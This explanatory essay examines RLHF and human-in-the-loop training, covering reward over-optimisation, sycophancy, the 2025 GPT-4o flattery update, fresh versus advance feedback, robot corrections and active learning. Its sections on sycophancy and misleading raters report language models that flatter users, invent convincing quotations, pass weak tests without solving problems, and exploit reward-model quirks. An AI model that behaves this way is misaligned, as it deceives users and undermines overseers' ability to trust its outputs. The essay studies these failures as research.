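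Random error in the scores would not be enough to cause this fall. Suppose quality and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and error has half the standard deviation of quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be 1.6 points better than average, so higher scores still mean better answers. The fall requires another kind of error. For instance, labellers who compared answers of 100 and 200 words may have been right to prefer the longer ones, but the reward model may then score a rambling answer of 1,000 words even higher.

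This experiment concerns the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from, which narrows with more judgements. It did not test whether people are reliable, because the gold model's labels contained no human mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing, and that larger datasets led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model.

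The benefit of more comparisons grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

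Aouad and colleagues also derived how far to optimise the model. Its KL divergence from the starting model should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies increasing the divergence by only about 0.7. Their theory assumes that the team chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, and they leave open whether choosing pairs based on earlier answers would work better.

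*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation.

### Approval and agreement

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would learn the biases in those choices. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them.

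Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in human comparisons published by Anthropic. They described each pair of responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though people also favoured truthful responses.

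Shapira's team tested whether reward models pick up this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. There, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made the output more sycophantic. On the other questions it made the output less sycophantic, so in most cases these reward models favoured the truth.

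Earlier measurements of sycophancy often didn't distinguish it from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

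| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to pick the more helpful response | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The preference for agreement was small overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The website's users strongly favoured responses that endorsed their mistaken moral claims, while the international annotators slightly favoured responses that didn't. These results count against the idea that people simply reward flattery and suggest that the outcome depends on who judges and what question they answer. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data, and the length example shows that a small preference in the data can become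 a large one in the policy.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

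Approval also failed as a test. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive signals. If the same bias affects both the training signal and the test, a good test result provides little reassurance.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account measures how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The case is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up data in particular.

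### Raters who accept wrong answers

Raters can also approve an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more likely. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which outputs came from the RLHF-trained model.

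| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

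The outputs were hardly more correct than before training. On the story questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing quotations. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

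Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up produced much of this effect. The reward models for the story questions never received the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy received only the opening of each story. In about 87% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could learn little except how to sound right.

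Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. The original human results still show that training can produce wrong answers that are harder to catch. On the story questions, though, those results are better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check an answer than of what RLHF normally does.

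*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of one model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common on a test called Marketplace. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

### Raters who want different things

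The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement between labellers as noise, but the 72% agreement in the Reddit project has at least two possible explanations. If all labellers shared one standard and each independently followed it 83% of the time, they would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of pairs. If they never made mistakes but 83% wanted one thing and 17% wanted the opposite, agreement would also be 72%. More votes would correct the errors in the first case but only outvote the minority more reliably in the second.

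Evaluators can disagree about matters of fact as well as taste. Wen's evaluators judged whether programs worked, and the correlation between two evaluators' judgements was only 0.63, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

When people do want different things, comparisons lose information about how much they care. Suppose 60 people prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, and they value three possible answers as follows:

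| Answer | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Long | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

The medium answer is best on average, and nobody dislikes it. But in a comparison, the short answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so the reward model gives it the highest score. With a beta of 0.05 and a reference model that wrote all three equally often, the ideal policy would write the short answer more than 99% of the time, including for the forty people who value it at 2.

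Scoring the two groups separately would preserve the difference, but the team would need to know who belongs to which group. Ratings would record how strongly people feel, but people find it hard to rate consistently. Bhattacharjee's results suggest that real groups of raters can even have opposite preferences, which training a single reward model on all their choices would hide.

### Rewards that a program can check

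One proposed substitute removes the rater from the training loop and rewards the model when its answer matches a key, its program passes a set of tests, or its proof satisfies a checker. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards.

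People still supplied the knowledge behind these rewards. For each story question, three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer, and people had written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem. They did this work before training, as in supervised labelling, but the tests could then check any number of new programs. The rewards replaced quick judgements of outputs with slower, more careful work.

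A reward can be unreliable even when a program can check it. The two easy tests in Wen's main programming experiment were automatic, and the model learned to pass simple tests without solving the problems. One of its programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Even a complete check improves only the parts of a model's output that it covers. When the model earned rewards for choosing the right answer about a story, its explanations remained generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. No complete check is available for tasks such as giving advice or writing a good summary.

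### Feedback from other models

AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater, as in Constitutional AI, can cover such tasks. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for these methods, which may avoid inheriting raters' biases. Human knowledge still enters through the written principles and through the text and feedback used to train the judging model.

The judging model can also bring back the bias its developers wanted to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy, but the model's instructions for social harmony were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

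They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on verdicts from a judge that followed these instructions. For each of 20 values, they compared it with a model trained to favour the opposite of that value. The models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The models trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training.

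The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that AI feedback can teach sycophancy, but not how often it does so in practice.

### What defenders of human feedback reply

Defenders argue that these failures are reasons to choose raters more carefully. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from hired annotators, which standard RLHF uses, and clicks from users, who may reward whatever pleases them at that moment. Shapira's team conjectures that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because people favour answers that match their own mistakes. Chatbot Arena collects choices this way, and its users' strong preference for agreement on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ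 in too many other ways to confirm it.

The evidence that experts are more reliable judges is mixed. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that users' approval had hidden, and the company now says it should have given their doubts more weight. But the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. In Wen's study, evaluators with relevant experience and a financial reason to be accurate still accepted many wrong outputs.

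Another reply is to help raters check a model's output. A second model can break the task into smaller parts, write tests, point out possible errors or argue for the opposite answer before the person decides. Wen and colleagues list studies of all four methods but note that most did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. Their own evaluators could write and run tests, yet were still misled by incorrect programs that worked on simple cases. How much assistance helps therefore depends on whether it reveals the errors a trained model is likely to make.

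Developers can also correct a known bias in the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreeing with false claims that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training.

Defenders of human-in-the-loop training point out that labels written in advance contain errors and biases too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured two kinds of sycophancy in 13 versions of five model families, from pretraining to release. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a claim that a wrong answer was right. Even models with only pretraining shifted towards the claimed answer, and they shifted more when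 the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. This form of deference therefore existed before anyone trained the models on approval.

The other kind of sycophancy was giving up a correct answer when the user objected without offering a reason. Models with only pretraining mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave them up more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised training after pretraining gave up most readily, and later training on comparisons reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage of training. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training caused these differences, but their results rule out comparisons as the only source of sycophancy.

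## Does fresh feedback beat the same amount collected in advance?

Labels written in advance and feedback gathered during training can both teach a model people's mistakes, so neither is better by default. A team that can pay for a fixed number of hours has to decide whether to use them all before training or save some for judging the model's output later. Most of the many experiments that seem to answer this question also change something besides when the feedback is collected.

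### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to meet three conditions:

- People put the same effort into both arms.
- Both arms use the same learning rule, including the same training settings and the same amount of practice on machine-scored outputs.
- The judgements differ only in when people gave them and which outputs they were about.

Counting judgements is a poor way to measure effort. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human choices with machine-made ones at equal dollar cost instead of equal number. The machine-made choices gave good results for as little as $200 to $400. On a helpfulness task, human choices caught up only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and on summarising they didn't catch up at any budget tested. Matching the two by number would have hidden this difference in price. It could also hide extra time spent on fresh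 feedback. If people need 30 seconds to compare two early outputs but 45 seconds to compare two later, better ones, then 10,000 choices take 83 hours when collected in advance and 125 when collected fresh.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used source of human choices did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the topics. A comparison of fresh feedback with feedback collected in advance therefore needs to draw both from the same pool of raters.

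The learning rule matters because gains from a better rule can be mistaken for gains from better feedback. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, for instance, online training outperformed offline training without any new human judgements.

Other "online" experiments collect no new human judgements either. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaced people with a preference model trained on existing datasets, explaining that open-source groups usually can't afford human feedback during training. In *CroCo* (2026), which used the same outside reward model in both arms, offline DPO improved on its starting point, while online DPO stayed close to it throughout. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit features that the reward model overrated. Swamy's result was the opposite, but neither experiment tests whether a team should collect new human judgements.

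### Replies from newer models, judged by crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came close to a fair test with real raters. Researchers at Anthropic were training a chatbot on crowdworkers' comparisons of replies. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of very good replies in the data. So they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best RLHF-trained models, then retrained on the old and new comparisons together, in rounds like those of the Reddit project.

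Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the original data. But the new model had also received about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment with two models of 52 billion parameters. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of replies from early models without RLHF. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally between those early models, a system in which a reward model picked the best of several replies, and the RLHF-trained models. The training settings were the same, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

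The two arms used the same number of comparisons, but perhaps not the same number of labelling hours. A reward model trained on all the data predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the RLHF-trained ones. Better replies are harder to tell apart, and people may have taken longer to compare them.

A greater difficulty is that the mixture contained better and more varied replies as well as newer ones. A team could take good replies from another strong model and have people judge all of them before training begins. The policy in the refreshed arm was trained from scratch on a finished collection, as in offline training. The experiment is good evidence that people should judge outputs like those the final model will write, but it doesn't show that they must do so while the model is learning. With one training run per arm, part of the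 difference could also be luck.

Old judgements seem to transfer poorly to new outputs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers kept adding batches of human comparisons. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted about 55–60% of the choices in later batches for one kind of chat data and 50–55% for another (guessing would get 50%). As the developers added batches, accuracy across all the data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for the first kind and from 57.3% to 65.0% for the second. Part of this rise must come from having more data, and the later reward models had also trained on comparisons from the newer batches. A fair test would have compared them with a reward model given the same number of extra comparisons of older outputs.

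### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger advantage. The team started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had gone through supervised training but not RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. For each prompt, a model wrote responses and a simulated rater chose between two of them. The team processed the prompts in batches of 64 and compared four ways of organising the work.

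| Arm | Responses the rater compared | How training proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | One reward model, then one policy, after all the choices were in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy, replaced every 400 batches (25,600 choices) | A new reward model and policy each time, trained from the starting point on all choices so far |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | A small update to the reward model and the policy after every batch |
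| Online with informative pairs | The two of those 16 whose comparison was most uncertain | The same, with extra networks to measure uncertainty |

The team looked for informative pairs by finding those on which the predictions of 100 small networks, all added to one reward model, differed most. Christiano's team had done the same with three separate reward models. If all 100 networks give the first response a 90% chance of winning, the rater's choice will probably add little information. If half give it a 20% chance and half give it 80%, the choice will show which half is nearer the truth. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

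The team measured each policy by how often the rater preferred its responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than the offline arm. The arm with informative pairs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline arm's result with 200,000.

A reward model, not a person, made all of these choices. It was built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and used that probability to choose at random. Every choice therefore derived from older human judgements. That is acceptable in a simulation, because the learner had no access to those judgements and had to query the reward model. The experiment measures how many queries it takes to learn one fixed set of preferences.

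Real raters would make the task harder. They disagree with one another, get tired, and may not choose according to the formula that the learner's reward model assumes, which the simulator followed exactly. The simulator also graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would have scored well because of them. Human raters would also slow the training down. At 64 choices per update, collecting 20,000 choices would require more than 300 pauses in training while people answer.

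The arms also differed in their learning rule. In the offline and periodic arms, the training signal for a response was p − 0.5, where p is the reward model's estimate of its chance of beating its rival. In the online arms, the team added a small positive number, called an "affirmative nudge", to this signal. If p is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, the signals without the nudge are +0.10 and −0.10. A nudge of 0.05 changes them to +0.15 and −0.05, so training encourages the first response more than it discourages the second. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual remedies, learning more slowly or going back to an earlier version, gave worse results.

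The online arms also trained on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 16, including responses to extra prompts that the rater never saw, while the offline arm trained on randomly drawn pairs. The tenfold saving therefore comes from a mix of fresher outputs, better questions and a better learning rule, and the share due to each is unknown.

The periodic arm gives cleaner evidence because it used the same learning rule as the offline arm but had the rater judge newer responses, and it did much better. Comparing the two online arms shows that choosing informative pairs also helps. But no arm chose informative pairs from the starting model's responses. A team could do that with a fixed dataset and might keep some of the saving.

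Asghari and colleagues also predict a gain of 1,000 times, with a million online choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, since the billion is 5,000 times as many choices as they had prompts for. They fitted each arm's win rate with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted to the results. Under this formula every method eventually wins almost every comparison, and a method with a larger b gets there faster. Going from 20,000 online choices to a million multiplies them by 50. For the prediction to hold, the matching number of offline choices must rise from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000, or 50 to the power of 2.18. If the true power were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230 times instead of 1,000. And if either arm levelled off below a perfect win rate, the formula would no longer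 apply.

Theory gives some support to choosing comparisons carefully. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy that only samples its usual outputs may almost never produce an unusual but excellent one, so nobody gets to judge it. Their method records how outputs differed in past comparisons and favours outputs that differ in other ways. In the simplest case, the uncertainty about one kind of difference is proportional to 1/√(1 + k), where k is the number of earlier comparisons that tested it. After 99 comparisons of short against long answers, the uncertainty about length is a tenth of that about an untested feature. Their guarantee assumes an idealised rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't settle the question for real people.

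### Learning from live users

A company with millions of users can train on their feedback without pausing for hired raters to answer. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor says the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The company releases new versions of it throughout the day and trains on what users accept and reject. It says most other developers train on static datasets or pay labellers.

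In 2025 Cursor reported that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Suppose users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before. They would now see 79 and accept 32% of them, which is still about 25, while the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. That benefits programmers, and it came from people's responses to the product's own outputs. But the figures compare a new model with an old one, so they don't show what training on the same number of stored responses would have achieved.

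Users of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The company has also had to change Composer's reward after monitoring revealed an unwanted shift in the agent's behaviour, so this kind of fresh feedback still needs human oversight.

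Recent data has an advantage when tastes change, but a test can easily favour it for other reasons. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a model that suggests opening messages for a conversation. Versions trained on more recent slices of user data, each covering about a week, scored higher. But the scores came from the newest version of the company's ranking model, and earlier versions of that ranking model had scored the older training data. The versions trained on recent data had therefore learned from a ranking model more like the one used to test them.

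A company could run a better test by randomly sending half its users to a model trained on this month's responses and half to an otherwise identical model trained on an equal number of older ones. *CARE* (2026) describes part of such a design for customer service. In seven regions, the developers served some users with their own model and others with the existing one over the same period, so a holiday rush or a faulty product would affect both. They also tested every version on the same 559 simulated cases. But the two models came from different developers, and the software around their own model changed between versions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of fresh feedback.

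### Robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections

Robots offer a more direct test, because success is easier to define. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL that trains real robot arms as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm through successes and failures for about five minutes, and a program learns from the camera images to recognise success.
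2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises and earns a reward when the program recognises success. The operator watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck, then hands back control.
4. The system trains the policy by reinforcement learning, drawing half of each batch from human demonstrations and corrections and half from the data collected during practice.

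The operator steps in often at first and then less and less. The tasks included fitting parts to a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, passing an object between two arms, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
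| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, average success rose from 49.7% to 100%, and the robot's average completion time fell from 9.6 seconds to 5.4. The robot was faster partly because reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%, success after 50 steps counts for 0.61 and success after 100 steps for only 0.37. Imitation learning, by contrast, copies the operator's pace, including any hesitation.

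People were in the loop in both arms of nearly all these comparisons. The imitation arm used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over. It had the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections. HG-DAgger copied the corrections, while HIL-SERL also learned from its own successes and failures. The comparisons therefore test how a robot should use corrections, although the results are sometimes taken as proof that people should stay in the loop. The exceptions were the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, where correcting the robot midway is impractical and the imitation arm learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

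Versions of the system without corrections can help show whether corrections matter. Luo and colleagues tested such versions on three tasks, two of which allowed the operator to make corrections.

| Learning rule and human data | Memory card | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitation with corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
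| Reinforcement learning with 20 to 30 demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

With imitation learning, corrections helped on the memory card task, but the 6-point gap on the dashboard task could easily be due to chance, with 100 trials per method. With reinforcement learning, corrections made a very large difference on both tasks. A likely reason is that the robot gets no reward until it completes the whole task. Two arms that have to grip, lift, turn and align a dashboard panel may never succeed by chance, even after 200 demonstrations, which leaves the robot no success to learn from. An operator who takes over near the end can show it how to succeed from wherever it went wrong. On pan-flipping, though, reinforcement learning reached 100% from demonstrations alone.

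This is the best evidence for fresh human input on robots, because the learning rule stayed the same. The amount of human effort may not have been equal, however. At the team's rough figure of ten seconds per run, 200 demonstrations contain about 33 minutes of steering. An operator who supervised the memory-card robot for its full hour and a half would have spent longer, though much of that time was spent watching. Extra time alone is still unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 100%.

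The corrections also began where the robot had got stuck, so they showed recoveries that ordinary demonstrations could not. Demonstrations recorded in advance could start from awkward positions too, but the experiment didn't test any. The results therefore don't show whether the operator had to be present during training or only had to show more recoveries.

### How good people's corrections are

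DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert's answers are right. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this assumption holds for people correcting a robot. Eight people with experience steering robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with the method from HIL-SERL. The study recorded about 2,000 runs containing about 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were corrections.

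The team judged each step by training a separate expert policy for each task and estimating how quickly the task could be finished after any given action. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. When the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, the average correction would take about 63 and the average demonstration step about 38. The robot ended 30.1% of the stretches under human control further from its goal than it started.

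One reason is that people tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while, not immediately after a bad action. By then the robot was often in an awkward position, and the operator had to work out what to do from there.

Part of the apparent error may come from how it is measured. A task can often be done well in several ways, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. If the expert policy learned to grip from the right, the first steps of a good grip from the left may score badly. Teegavarapu's team found such differences between people's actions and the robots' final policies, although both usually succeeded. The measure may therefore understate how well people teach. However, a robot that copies their actions in one situation and its own in another can end up mixing parts of two different plans.

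For both reasons, Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections mainly as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the estimated value of each action a person took during a correction. The robot then tries similar actions more often, and the task's reward determines whether it keeps them. As the person steps in less, actions with bonuses make up less of the data, so the bonuses have less influence.

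The bonus has to apply only to the corrected steps. Suppose it is 0.5, and a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the step just before the takeover would gain 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because it led to a step with a bonus. But that step helped get the robot into trouble, so the robot would learn to get stuck. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides what the robot tries next. The other includes only the task's reward and determines how much credit earlier steps get.

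Four people then supervised robots that learned by six different methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest corrections, while HIL-SERL's method failed to learn in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On real robots, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than that of the other methods, with about 30% less human effort. When the team used simulated corrections from a perfect expert, plain imitation did nearly as well as Q-OIL. These experiments, like most of HIL-SERL's, compared ways of using corrections and did not test whether a team should collect them.

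Humanoid robots are harder to steer, and copying people's corrections can make them perform worse. *ROVE* (2026), from a team at XPENG Robotics and several universities, tested a humanoid on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. Operators who took over often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its position. A policy that copied all of these corrections did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers instead used a learned estimate of progress to favour the better actions. Over three rounds of new runs and corrections, success rose from 9 to 16 of 20 trials on the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 of 30 with the toaster.

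Each round provided more data as well as fresher feedback, so the improvement alone doesn't show that corrections beat demonstrations. In a separate test, more demonstrations also improved the policy, but the robots trained that way rarely recovered from failures, and the case for fresh feedback is strongest for recovery.

### The experiment that would settle the question

For language models, a decisive test would compare fresh feedback with feedback collected in advance, starting both arms from the same supervised model and randomly assigning raters from one pool. Both arms would get the same number of paid hours and use the same learning rule, including any nudge and any machine-scored practice.

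| Arm | When people judge | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | Before training | The starting model's outputs |
| Fresh | During training | The latest policy's outputs |
| Delayed | During training | The starting model's outputs |
| Replay | No new judging | A new model trains on the fresh arm's judgements, all available from the start |

The delayed arm shows whether raters get better with practice or change their standards over time. The replay arm separates the effect of the judgements' content from the effect of their timing, and it needs no extra rating. If the fresh arm beats the advance arm and the replay arm does as well as the fresh arm, the benefit comes from which outputs people judged. Another team with a similar model could then use the same judgements as a fixed dataset. If the replay arm does worse than the fresh arm, a model needs judgements of its own outputs as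 it learns in order to get the full benefit.

Each rating arm should have two versions, one with random pairs and one with pairs chosen to be informative, so that the benefit of better pairs isn't mistaken for a benefit of fresh feedback. People who did none of the rating should compare the final models without knowing which is which. With 1,600 such comparisons, a true 55–45 split would be four standard errors from a tie.

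At one minute per choice, 20,000 choices take about 333 hours, so the three rating arms would need about 1,000 hours with random pairs and another 1,000 with informative ones. Repeating the test would add many more hours of rating, because each new run of the fresh arm produces different outputs that need their own judgements. Repeats are still necessary, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

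The amount of data collected before the test also needs to vary. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much a policy loses while it learns from people's comparisons, and the limit shrinks as the number of earlier demonstrations grows. With T rounds of comparisons and n demonstrations, one part of it is proportional to

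√T × √ln(1 + T/n).

For 1,000 rounds, raising the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 cuts this part by about 61%. Fresh feedback might therefore be much better than the same amount collected in advance when the starting model is weak, but make little difference when it is strong.

The robot version should count all of the operator's time, including watching and resetting. The operator would correct one robot as it learns. For the other, the operator would spend the same number of hours before training, partly on ordinary demonstrations and partly on recoveries from positions where an earlier robot had got stuck. Both robots would then practise for the same length of time with the same reinforcement learning method. If the dashboard robot still failed every time without live corrections, it would be hard to argue that a better fixed dataset could replace them.

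## Does the loop save human effort?

Researchers developed active learning hoping that people could label far fewer examples if the model selected them. For example, suppose a factory rejects every part whose reading on a gauge from 0 to 1 is above some threshold, and a model has to find that threshold to within 0.001 by selecting parts for an inspector to label. It starts with a part at 0.5. If the inspector rejects it, the threshold is lower, so the model selects a part at 0.25 next. Each label halves the remaining range, and ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024.

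A model given labels for randomly chosen parts learns only from the ones that happen to fall closest to the threshold. It takes about 1,000 random readings to get neighbours 0.001 apart on average, so this model needs on the order of 1,000 labels. Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε if the parts are chosen at random, but only to log(1/ε) if the model chooses them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same example as the standard case of an exponential saving. A model that chooses its parts still needs a large pool of unlabelled ones to choose from, but these are usually easy to get.

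### Why the gain shrinks

The halving method assumes an inspector who never makes a mistake. An inspector who is wrong one time in ten has only a 35% chance of answering ten questions correctly, and a single wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 92% if the mistakes are independent. This takes 50 labels, still far fewer than 1,000.

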